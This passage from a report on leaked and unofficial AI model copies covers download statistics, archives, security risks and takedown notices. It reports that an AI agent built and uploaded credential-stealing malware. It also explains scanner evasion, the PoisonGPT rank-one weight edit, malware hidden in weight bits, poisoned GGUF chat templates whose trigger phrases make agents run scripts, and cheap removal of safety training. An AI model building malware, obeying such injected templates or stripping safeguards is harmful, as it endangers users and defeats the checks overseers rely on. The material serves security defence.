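박 (2026), in *LibreAGI*, found that on 30 November that catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB, all matching the originals on Hugging Face. Of these, 23 were models that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests. The originals were all still available on Hugging Face the next day, without registration, so LibreAGI had not yet saved any of them from disappearing.

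These archives would not have preserved most of the disputed models. LibreAGI accepts only three licences, which don't include those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Llama. It also requires the source to be a public Hugging Face page, so somebody has to archive a model before its developer deletes it or find a mirror on Hugging Face afterwards. Pirate Face's torrents can still fetch files directly from Hugging Face, so its sharers don't have to serve the files themselves until a model is gone.

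### Preserving a model against its developer's wishes

Alvy argues that archives of models are useful as a historical record and to people working with AI. The case is strongest for research, because repeating an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 requires the same weights. This includes research on the model's dangers, such as testing whether it produces the images that Thiel warned about.

Thiel was concerned that such a model remains available to everyone. A mirror that doesn't screen downloaders is as useful to someone making abusive images as to someone repeating an experiment. Deletion can still hinder casual users once the files are out, although supporters of copying often call it pointless by then. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the mirror let these users carry on within about a week.

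A restricted archive could meet much of the research need by publishing a withdrawn model's hash and giving the weights only to people who explain what they want to test. Vetting applicants would have its usual drawbacks, including the risk of a leak. Most software that loads an old image model doesn't need that particular model, and its owner could switch to a newer one with a day or two of work.

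The developer's explanation for withdrawing a model also affects how to judge the people who upload it again. Runway described its deletion as routine housekeeping, which gave well-meaning archivists no reason not to mirror the model. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice citing misuse, so people who mirrored the large model afterwards knew they were undoing a safety decision. The Civitai archivists have the weakest claim to be preserving a record, because they disguised their uploads and the people depicted had the most to lose.

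## What download and repository counts show

The download figure on a model's page covers only that repository, usually for one month. Tracking many models over several years requires Hugging Face's internal records. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to count 2.2 billion downloads, week by week, from June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads, and leaves 851,000 models. It counts each user at most once per model per day, so a program that fetches the same file 50 times in an afternoon adds one download.

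Automated programs still inflate the figures for old models. The software vLLM, for example, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests, though hardly anyone uses it for anything else. To reduce this effect, most of the study's rankings count a download only if the model was created within the previous year. The rule suits a study of what is currently popular, but it omits long-lived bootlegs. From spring 2024 it would exclude every copy of LLaMA uploaded in the first weeks after the leak, however many downloads those copies still had.

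### Gated models and repackaged copies

Annotators recorded whether each of the most popular models was gated. Gated models accounted for almost none of the group's downloads up to 2022, then 1.5% in 2023, 4.4% in 2024 and 3.6% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues describe gating as on the rise, which is true of the whole period but not of the last year. The share can fall even if developers gate as many models as before, because users of gated models may go to ungated mirrors. The annotators saw only each model's current settings, so a model that was once gated and later opened could count as ungated throughout.

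Repackaged copies have become a large share of downloads. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recently created models in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded developer of original models. The others were comfy, which serves users of ComfyUI, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers. All three work mainly with models that anyone may download, so most of their copies are probably permitted. According to Hugging Face (2026), such intermediaries decide much of what typical users can run.

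The ranking allows one rough comparison between an official model and a copy. A four-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, prepared for the software MLC, accounted for 1.0% of recent downloads. Meta's own gated page for the model isn't in the top ten, so its share was at most about 0.8%. The copy may have been downloaded more because it needed no registration, but it was also smaller and ready to use. MLC can also run models inside a web browser, and a website that uses it may have each visitor's browser fetch the weights, so many of the people counted may never have chosen a model.

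### Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5

DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded model created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.8% of downloads. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were also in the top five, *stable-diffusion-v1-5* in second place with 2.4% and *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* in fifth with 1.1%. Runway had published the original in 2022, but the copies counted as new because a re-upload gets a new creation date. People uploaded them after Runway deleted its page.

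The ranking doesn't list the owners. The "archive" entry matches the name of Comfy-Org's copy. The other is probably the popular volunteer mirror, though other copies have the same name, including one whose *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* disclaims any connection with Runway. A Hugging Face user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the missing Runway page for a licence problem and asked for access. Someone replied that the page no longer existed and recommended the volunteer mirror.

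Together the two entries had 3.5% of recent downloads, more than DeepSeek-R1's official page, though this comparison leaves out the many repackaged copies of R1. Some of the 3.5% must come from programs that the one-year rule was meant to exclude, because a model's automated downloads can move to its new address and look recent. In *Change model repo id*, for example, hysts, a member of Hugging Face's staff, edited a demonstration program to load the model from the mirror instead of from Runway. Everyone who ran the program afterwards would use the mirror without choosing it.

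The dataset can't show how downloads changed when Runway withdrew the model. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that the dataset omits anything removed, renamed or made private before the researchers collected their data. Runway's page and its nearly two years of downloads are therefore missing. Any unauthorised copies that Hugging Face removed after a complaint are missing too, so the dataset understates how common they were.

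### How altered models are recopied

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts copies, rather than downloads, of models that people altered to stop them refusing requests and then published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 altered originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

Most of these models derive from models their developers had published, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so they are not leaks, though some may break a licence term. They are still useful evidence of how unauthorised copies can spread, because those copies can use the same accounts and file formats.

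More than a thousand accounts produced altered models, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging was far more concentrated.

| Account | Repackaged copies | Share of all 8,164 |
|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% |

These three made 52% of the copies, calculated from unrounded figures. They may be only two independent groups, since RichardErkhov claims to be a member of "Team mradermacher". The team takes requests from the public, and its page has about 3,000 discussions.

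10a Labs argues that removing an original does little to reduce a model's availability, because copies remain under other accounts and on other services. This is convincing for popular models. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 repackaged copies, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, so many may have none. Deleting the page for one of those might remove the model's only public copy.

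Hugging Face no longer hosts Triangle104's account or its models. 10a Labs says that copies survive elsewhere but doesn't report how many of the 936 models it found there. The case shows that a host can remove a large supplier, but removing RichardErkhov's account would take down more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them unrelated to the 364 altered ones.

The totals are approximate. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted 17,727 search results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The figures also count pages, so the same weights may be counted more than once.

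Having many copies online doesn't mean that many people use them. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend altered models. New programs became more common from mid-2025, several months before the largest increase in new altered models. The instructions for 43% of the programs mention Ollama, which can install a model with one command, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This fits the earlier prediction that effort strongly affects which copy people choose, and means that many users of these models never appear in Hugging Face's figures.

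### What counts as a download

Public download counts are cruder than the records Longpre and colleagues used. According to its *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face in October 2024 counted every request for certain files as a download, including requests only for information about a file, such as whether it had changed. For most models, this file is a short configuration file, so a program can add to the count without fetching any weights.

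The rules also differ by format. Each file in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, counts separately. If a developer publishes a model in the usual format and a volunteer offers 12 quantised versions as GGUF files, copying the developer's whole page adds one download and copying the volunteer's adds 12. This makes repackaged copies look more popular, though the effect is usually smaller than in this example because most people download a single GGUF file.

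Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated tests and bots inflate the counts, especially for small models. The counts miss use when a company downloads a model once and runs it on thousands of machines, when cloud services keep their own copies, and when people use other hubs, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Lambert and Brand still find that Hugging Face downloads broadly agree with other signs of use.

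Downloads and use can diverge for particular developers. Lambert and Brand also report figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Cumulative downloads of its Llama models kept growing, reaching 476 million by March 2026. OpenRouter's customers differ from people who run models at home, but the contrast suggests that steady downloads don't necessarily mean steady use.

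Model hubs also don't count torrent downloads of leaked models. A listing site may show how many people are currently sharing a file, which is different from how many have downloaded it. The first people to download the leaked LLaMA used a torrent, so even a perfect record from Hugging Face would not include them.

### Measuring displacement

Despite these problems, weekly counts could give a useful estimate of displacement. The simplest measure is the unofficial share, which is a model's unofficial downloads divided by its total downloads. To see what an official release changed, a researcher would track this share for several weeks before and after it, and do the same for comparable models whose developers changed nothing.

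The unofficial share of downloads can fall because new users choose the official release, even if nobody stops using an unofficial copy, so researchers also need to track the number of unofficial downloads.

Suppose a developer has offered a model only to approved applicants while other people have shared unauthorised copies. It then opens the model to everyone. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Weekly downloads | Week before release | Fourth week after |
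|---|---|---|
| Model, unofficial copies | 800 | 400 |
| Model, official copy | 200 | 3,600 |
| Model, unofficial share | 80% | 10% |
| Comparison models, unofficial copies | 1,000 | 700 |
| Comparison models, official copies | 250 | 175 |
| Comparison models, unofficial share | 80% | 80% |

The release displaced about 160 unofficial downloads a week, or 29% of the number expected without it. Unofficial downloads of the released model fell from 800 to 400 a week, but those of the comparison models also fell by 30% because the models were getting older. Without the release, unofficial downloads of the first model would probably have fallen by about the same proportion, to 560. Displacement was therefore far from complete, even though the unofficial share fell by 70 percentage points for the released model and didn't change for the others.

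In general, if *U* is the number of unofficial downloads of the released model and *C* is the number for the comparison models, the estimate is

displaced downloads = *U* before × (*C* after ÷ *C* before) − *U* after

In this example, the official copy gained 3,400 weekly downloads, of which about 160 (under 5%) could have come from people who would otherwise have taken an unofficial copy. A developer who cited the 3,600 official downloads as proof of displacement would be greatly exaggerating the effect.

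The estimate depends heavily on how much unofficial downloads of the comparison models fell. If they had fallen by 50%, the expected number would be 400 and the release would have displaced nobody. If they had fallen by 10%, the expected number would be 720 and the estimate would double to 320. The Hulu estimate was uncertain because only nine series had changed, and even fewer leaked models have later had an official release.

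To choose comparison models, a researcher could follow Lambert and Brand, who compare each model with others of similar size at the same number of days after release. They match on size because a 1.5-billion-parameter model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Their benchmark is the tenth-highest download count in the size class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 19 times the benchmark after a week and 20 times after 180 days. MiniMax M2.1, in the same class, fell from 4.2 times the benchmark after a week to 0.8 times after 90 days. Because downloads of similar-sized models can differ this much over time, a researcher would need several comparison models, preferably ones whose downloads had moved together before the release.

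### What else could move the numbers

A takedown campaign at the time of the official release would also reduce unofficial downloads. If Hugging Face deleted half the copies that week, a researcher using the formula would attribute the whole drop to the release. Recording when each copy disappeared would help, but it would still be hard to separate two causes that began together.

An edit to popular software can redirect thousands of downloads at once, as happened on a small scale when the demonstration program switched to the Stable Diffusion mirror. If the edit points users to an official release, that release does displace unauthorised copies, but only because one programmer decided to make the change. Counting the downloads as thousands of separate choices would make the result look far more certain than it is.

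If a developer announces a release date, some users may wait for the official version, as Civitai did with SDXL 1.0. Unofficial downloads in the week before release would then be unusually low, and using that week as the baseline would understate displacement. A baseline from before the announcement avoids this, but a leak one day before release, like that of Llama 3.1 405B, leaves no time to establish one.

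A major release can also affect the comparison models. Llama 2, for example, was an attractive replacement for both the first LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture and might therefore be chosen as the comparison. If Llama 2 drew users away from both, the formula would treat OpenLLaMA's decline as ordinary ageing and underestimate how many people left the leaked model.

Classifying the copies is harder than counting them. After an open release, volunteers quickly publish quantised versions, most of them permitted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports, for example, that 13 of the 18 models derived directly from IBM's Granite 3.1 were quantised versions. Counting such versions as unofficial would hide displacement. A researcher could avoid this by listing the unauthorised copies that existed before the release and tracking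 only those. The licence shown on a copy's page is not a reliable way to make this list. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive as people adapt a model, sometimes in conflict with the original terms.

Even a perfect version of the test would miss people who keep running a copy they already have. The economic model predicts that these people switch slowest, so the test would probably overstate how complete displacement was.

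### Who could run the test

Longpre and colleagues, 10a Labs, and Lambert and Brand did not run this test. Hugging Face is best placed to run it because it can count users of official and unofficial copies in the same way. Developers can't make the full comparison because the daily download counts Hugging Face gives publishers, and the more detailed logs it sells them, cover only the models they published themselves.

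Outsiders can record the public counters every day, as Lambert and Brand have done since July 2025. The usual counter covers the last 30 days, so its daily change combines new downloads with old ones dropping out. An all-time counter is also available, but users reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that it sometimes goes down, so subtracting one week's total from the next can give a negative number of downloads.

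The dataset that Longpre and colleagues released is a better starting point for studying past cases. It might cover NovelAI's release of its old image model in August 2024, if both the official page and deepghs' copy of the leaked version passed the 200-download threshold. It should also contain weekly downloads of huggyllama's copy of the first LLaMA, so a researcher could see how they changed when Llama 2 was released. It would omit any copies that Hugging Face had deleted by 2025, so users who moved from a deleted copy to huggyllama's would look like new demand.

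## Security risks of unofficial copies

Download counts include infected files as well as perfect copies. In the earlier worked example, the programmer subtracted 15 points for the risk of malware, and an official release attracts newcomers partly by removing that risk. The size of the risk depends mostly on the type of file and on whether the programmer can check it against an original.

### Files that run code when opened

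Many model files use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order to load the file. Most are harmless, such as storing a number or making a list. But some objects need a function to rebuild them, so the file can also include instructions to call a function with a given input. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can use this to call the function that runs operating-system commands. Opening the file then runs the attacker's command, and the model may load and work normally afterwards.

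Hugging Face released another format, safetensors, in September 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file begins with details of each block of weights, such as its name and shape, and the rest is numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function. It also can't store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run, so some developers still use pickle.

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, offers a partial remedy. Since version 2.6, its loader has by default blocked any function outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model this loader would reject. To load one of those models, users have to approve the extra functions or turn off the protection, and some software turns it off automatically.

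*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. Of the 22,834 model files in them, 13,466 (59%) used formats the researchers class as unsafe. The researchers tried adding a harmless command to 10,528 of these files and got it to run in 96% of cases. The files weren't dangerous as published, but anyone who uploaded a copy could have added a harmful one.

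The 59% figure is broad because it includes ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, where the researchers' attack works only if the victim also runs a command stored in the file's notes. Malware was much rarer. Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment, monitored them, and found 14 malicious files. Nine gave a stranger remote control of the computer. Most of the other five, including one that only printed "pwnd!", looked like experiments.

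A year later, pickle was still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. The earlier figure of 59% counted files rather than repositories, so the two figures aren't evidence of a decline. Downloads of repositories containing pickle were still rising, although many of these repositories also offered the model in safetensors, so users could choose the safer file.

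### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, but its scanner flagged only 38% of the files that Casey and colleagues classed as unsafe. Just over half of the files it missed were in ONNX or in NumPy, a format for arrays of numbers. It missed these because it looked only for pickle. Even a warning may not tell users much. One of the nine remote-control files carried a warning about a function it used, but the warning didn't explain what the file did with that function.

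Scanners often work from a list of forbidden functions, so an attacker can evade them by using a function that isn't on the list. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that passed two leading scanners. One used functions missing from the lists, and the other called a forbidden function indirectly.

Some recent attackers put malicious code in the scripts that accompany a model rather than in the weights. A repository can include Python scripts, and the software that loads the model will run them if the user turns on the "trust remote code" setting. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, an Alibaba model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed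 cryptocurrency-mining software. Hugging Face's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and raised no alarm. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and warns that the download count doesn't show how many machines were infected.

On 24 November 2026, an AI agent uploaded files to Hugging Face that it presented as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2. The files stole login credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent tested them on its own machine and so published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another malicious model, which drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

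### Imitation pages

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation, but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the command at any time without editing the Hugging Face page.

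The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks someone almost certainly inflated both numbers, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. So we can't tell how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it.

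OpenAI's page for Privacy Filter was open to everyone, so nobody needed an unofficial copy. The malware's victims probably thought they had found the official release or something equivalent. An official release protects newcomers from malware only if they reach the right page, and a well-known release also gives impostors a name to imitate.

HiddenLayer found six other repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded on 24 April by an account called anthfu. Several were named like typical volunteer releases, such as a GGUF version of a Qwen model and an "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma. Hundreds of little-known accounts publish such versions, so an unfamiliar account name doesn't look suspicious.

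### Reused account names

Software usually finds a model on Hugging Face by its account and repository names. If a developer deletes its account, anyone can register the name again and upload a different model at the same address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the original accounts no longer existed. For one such model on each service, the team registered the abandoned name and uploaded a replacement containing code that gave it access to the environment running the model. It then removed the code. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

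When a developer deletes an account, software that requests its models gets an error message until someone else registers the name. Transferring a model to another account can be worse. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing software keeps working. If the developer later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the software receives the stranger's files, possibly without the software's owner noticing an interruption.

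A developer that withdraws a model but keeps its account still controls the model's address. For example, software that continues to request Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway would be at risk only if Runway also gave up its account.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no comparable change by either and says the risk remains. It advises developers to name an exact revision of a model in their software. Each revision has its own identifier, so if a stranger replaces the files, the download fails. Companies can also keep a checked copy on their own servers, which is safer than downloading from the original address.

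### Edited weights and hidden instructions

Safetensors stops a file from running commands, but it provides no way to check whether the weights are the ones the developer published. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by releasing PoisonGPT, an altered copy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. PoisonGPT named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon but otherwise behaved much like the original. On a test involving toxic text, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the misspelt name "EleuterAI".

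Mithril used a method called rank-one editing, which treats part of the model as a lookup table. A grid of weights, *W*, converts a list of numbers representing a subject, *k*, into another list representing what the model recalls about it, *Wk*. To make the model recall *v* instead, a simple version of the method replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new grid by *k* gives exactly *v*. If another subject's list is at right angles to *k*, the added term contributes nothing, so the result is the same as before. The full method also adjusts the change to affect other facts as little as possible. A general benchmark is therefore unlikely to reveal the edit unless it includes a question about the moon landing.

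Weights can also hide a program. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study, hid malware in the least important bits of a model's weights. In the usual 16-bit format, changing the last bit of a weight generally changes its value by no more than about 0.1%. One bit from each of the smallest LLaMA's 6.7 billion weights would hold about 840 MB. The hidden program does nothing until other software extracts it, and quantising the model would normally destroy it.

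In 2026, attackers found easier places to hide malicious programs and instructions. A GGUF file usually includes a chat template, which formats the conversation as text for the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two "uncensored" models from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software doesn't read. The template added a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract the program and start it. A second attacker's templates targeted AI agents, inserting an instruction to download and run a script when the user's message contained a trigger phrase.

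Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November and added the malicious instructions to the templates on 26 November, so someone who read a template on the first day would have found nothing wrong with it. Software set to load that revision would have kept the harmless template, but the Windows program was already in the file.

Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered all of Hugging Face's public model repositories and found five malicious ones, with a total of 2,428 downloads. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of repositories containing GGUF files at 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious. A repository picked at random is therefore unlikely to be malicious, but attackers choose names that people search for. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would not have detected a false fact like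 PoisonGPT's. Hugging Face disabled the five repositories, though Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available through Ollama.

### Faulty conversions

An unofficial copy can also be wrong by accident. In *Different results with llama-7b weights*, the Hugging Face user dcaffo compared two conversions of the smallest LLaMA by prompting both with "Hello my name is". The copy from huggyllama continued with an introduction for a 20-year-old student called Katie, while the one from decapoda-research kept repeating the prompt. dcaffo wondered whether huggyllama had fine-tuned its copy.

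The reply suggested that the decapoda-research copy might instead come from an outdated conversion, or that the difference might be due to chance, since a model usually picks each next word partly at random. Nobody in the thread settled the question. Someone could rule out chance by making both copies always choose the most probable word. If the answers still differed greatly, at least one copy would have a problem with its weights or settings.

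A conversion has to carry over the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces and assigns each a number, as well as the weights. If the converted copy assigns the wrong number to the marker for the start of a text, the model can give poor answers even if the weights are perfect. Users might then blame the model, as early users of LLaMA did for problems caused by poor default settings, and researchers could publish false results.

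### Checking a copy against a hash

A user can check a copy by calculating its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If the hashes match, the user can treat the copy as the developer's original, regardless of who supplied it.

The published hash has to come from a source the uploader doesn't control. An uploader who alters a model can calculate the hash of the altered version and post it beside the file. Checking against that hash would reveal a damaged download but not the alteration.

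An intruder on a model hub might be able to replace both a file and its hash. A developer can guard against this by also posting hashes on its own website. In July 2026, an intruder at Hugging Face obtained several service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models.

Checking the weights alone doesn't cover everything in a repository, as the following table shows.

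| Problem | Does using safetensors prevent it? | Does a matching hash for the weights rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Command added to a pickle file | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious script beside the weights | No | No, the script needs its own check |
| Malicious chat template | No | Only if the template is inside the checked file |
| Edited weights | No | Yes |
| Faulty tokeniser | No | Only if the tokeniser is inside the checked file |

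Downloaders can't use a hash to verify a copy of a leaked private model if the developer has never published one. Mistral's chief executive acknowledged the miqu leak, which confirmed that the leaked model was genuine. But anyone who later downloaded a copy from a third party still had no hash from Mistral to show that the file was unaltered.

A hash can't verify a repackaged copy against the original, because repackaging changes the hash. If the 16-bit weights have only been moved to another file format, a user with the original can load both files and compare the weights directly. Quantised weights should differ slightly. Suppose a block of weights runs from −0.06 to 0.09. The 16 levels of a simple four-bit format would be 0.01 apart, so every rounded weight should be within 0.005 of the original. If the original weight is 0.031, the copy should contain 0.03, and a value of 0.05 would be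 suspicious. Some formats choose their levels in more complicated ways, so a more reliable test is to quantise the original with the same software and settings and compare the results.

All these checks need an original, which an official release of the same model can provide but a successor release can't. Llama 2 gave people a safer model to download, but they can't use its weights to tell whether someone tampered with a copy of the first LLaMA. NovelAI's partial release has a different hash from the leaked file, but users can still compare the weights it includes.

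A developer could instead publish only the hash of a leaked model. That would protect people who were going to use the leak anyway, but it would also make the leak more attractive. In the worked example, removing the 15-point malware risk would raise the value of the unofficial copy from 50 to 65. A developer that wanted people to avoid the leak would therefore have good reason not to publish the hash unless it also planned to release the model.

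### Recall, repair and monitoring

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that anyone will adopt an update, and that products built on a model inherit its flaws. These developers are also much less able to monitor how people use their models.

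An official release doesn't restore this control, because the developer can't reach the people who download it either. But it does give the developer a trusted place to announce a problem and offer a corrected version. Software that always loads the newest official files would receive the correction automatically. Users who load an exact revision to protect against tampering would have to switch to the corrected version themselves, which delays the repair.

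Some safeguards survive a leak better than others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo because the model never learned it, and this would protect a stolen model as well as a published one. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful knowledge.

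Removing copies from hubs still hinders casual misusers, as Bengio and colleagues argue, but organised groups such as the Civitai archivists 404 Media described can weaken that effect. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first group of fake Qwen2 pages, 19 more appeared within days. A criminal with money at stake posted those pages, and people who like an old model may not try as hard to keep copies online.

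*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the risks of released weights as irreversible and international. It therefore recommends making society more resilient to misuse as well as trying to prevent it. For example, software companies could fix the security flaws that AI models are good at finding, which would help against attackers using either leaked or official models.

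### The dispute over harm

The clearest harm from known leaks involves images, such as the celebrity fakes that 4chan users made with the leaked Stable Diffusion. But the leak accounts for only the harm done in the few days before the official release.

The effect of the LLaMA leak is harder to judge. The two senators worried about it far more than Presser did, but there appears to be no public estimate of fraud or other crime due to the leak. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because people can run the model without leaving a record that others can see, and a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it.

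In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered open-weight models in general. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare a leak with. Many researchers use "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds beyond existing models and other technology. By this standard, a leaked model adds little risk if criminals already have something equally good. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can still add up. Ten releases that each raised a particular risk by 2% might each seem acceptable, but together they would raise it by about 22%.

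More capable recent models make the question more urgent. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In September Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request.

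Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering altered models to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, replies that an altered model isn't necessarily for criminal use. Hugging Face's experience partly supports his point. When its staff tried to analyse the July intrusion with commercial hosted models, the safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The staff instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also avoided sending stolen credentials to other companies.

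These arguments mostly concern models that developers released on purpose. A leak adds the most risk when the model is well ahead of anything people can already download. Probably none of the known leaks stayed well ahead for long, since official or rival models soon matched them. A stolen copy of a leading closed model would be well ahead. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so criminals might have a stolen model for months before anything as capable was legally available. The limited harm documented from past leaks is therefore a poor guide to how much harm such a theft would do.

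## Copyright, licences and takedown notices

A developer can't recall weights that other people have downloaded, but it can ask websites to stop hosting them. It usually does this with a takedown notice, which is quick and doesn't require going to court. But takedown notices depend on copyright, which may not protect weights. Contracts and trade secret law don't depend on copyright, but they mostly apply to the person who leaked a model, not the people who downloaded it afterwards.

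### How a takedown notice works

A single copyright claim in the United States can lead to damages of up to $150,000, which would be ruinous for a website that hosts files for millions of users. The DMCA protects such a site from liability for its users' uploads if it removes material when copyright owners complain in the proper form. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the procedure:

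1. The copyright owner sends GitHub a notice that identifies the work and the files that infringe its copyright.
2. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some files, GitHub first gives the user about one business day to change or delete them.
3. The user can send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake.
4. GitHub then restores the material, unless the copyright owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has filed a lawsuit.

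GitHub checks that a takedown notice has the required parts but leaves the parties to argue about its merits, so a notice can get a copy of a model removed even if the legal claim behind it is weak. To challenge it with a counter-notice, a user has to give a name and address, accept the authority of a federal court, and risk a lawsuit from a much richer opponent. If the developer doesn't sue after a counter-notice, the copy comes back, but if it sues and loses, the ruling may establish that anyone can copy its models.

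GitHub accepts these notices only for copyright complaints. A developer can't use one to report a broken contract or a stolen secret.

### NovelAI's notice

In November 2022, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository called ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver and 23 forks (copies made by other GitHub users). It was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user distributing NovelAI's model and code. The repository's instructions linked to the stolen files, and one folder contained code copied from "hydra", the system behind NovelAI's service.

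The copied code gave Anlatan its strongest claim, because programmers had written it and it was in the repository itself. The links were a weaker basis, because someone who links to a file can share responsibility for copyright infringement only if downloading the file is an infringement. Anlatan also claimed an "exclusive right to control distribution of means to access NovelAI", which is broader than anything copyright provides.

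GitHub gave the owners of at least some of the repositories a chance to delete the links and the copied code before it disabled anything. Of the 23 forks, 16 had "NovelAI" in their names where the original had "ImageAI", probably because the original's owner renamed it after those users made their copies.

The takedown notice to GitHub covered only links to the stolen model's weights. Copies of the model were still on Hugging Face almost three years later.

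### Meta's notice

Meta (2023) sent its notice through the company OpSec Online, targeting llama-dl, Presser's repository, which offered a script for downloading the weights. The notice identified the copyrighted work simply as "LLaMA", with a link to the announcement, and did not distinguish the weights from the software. Meta accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property.

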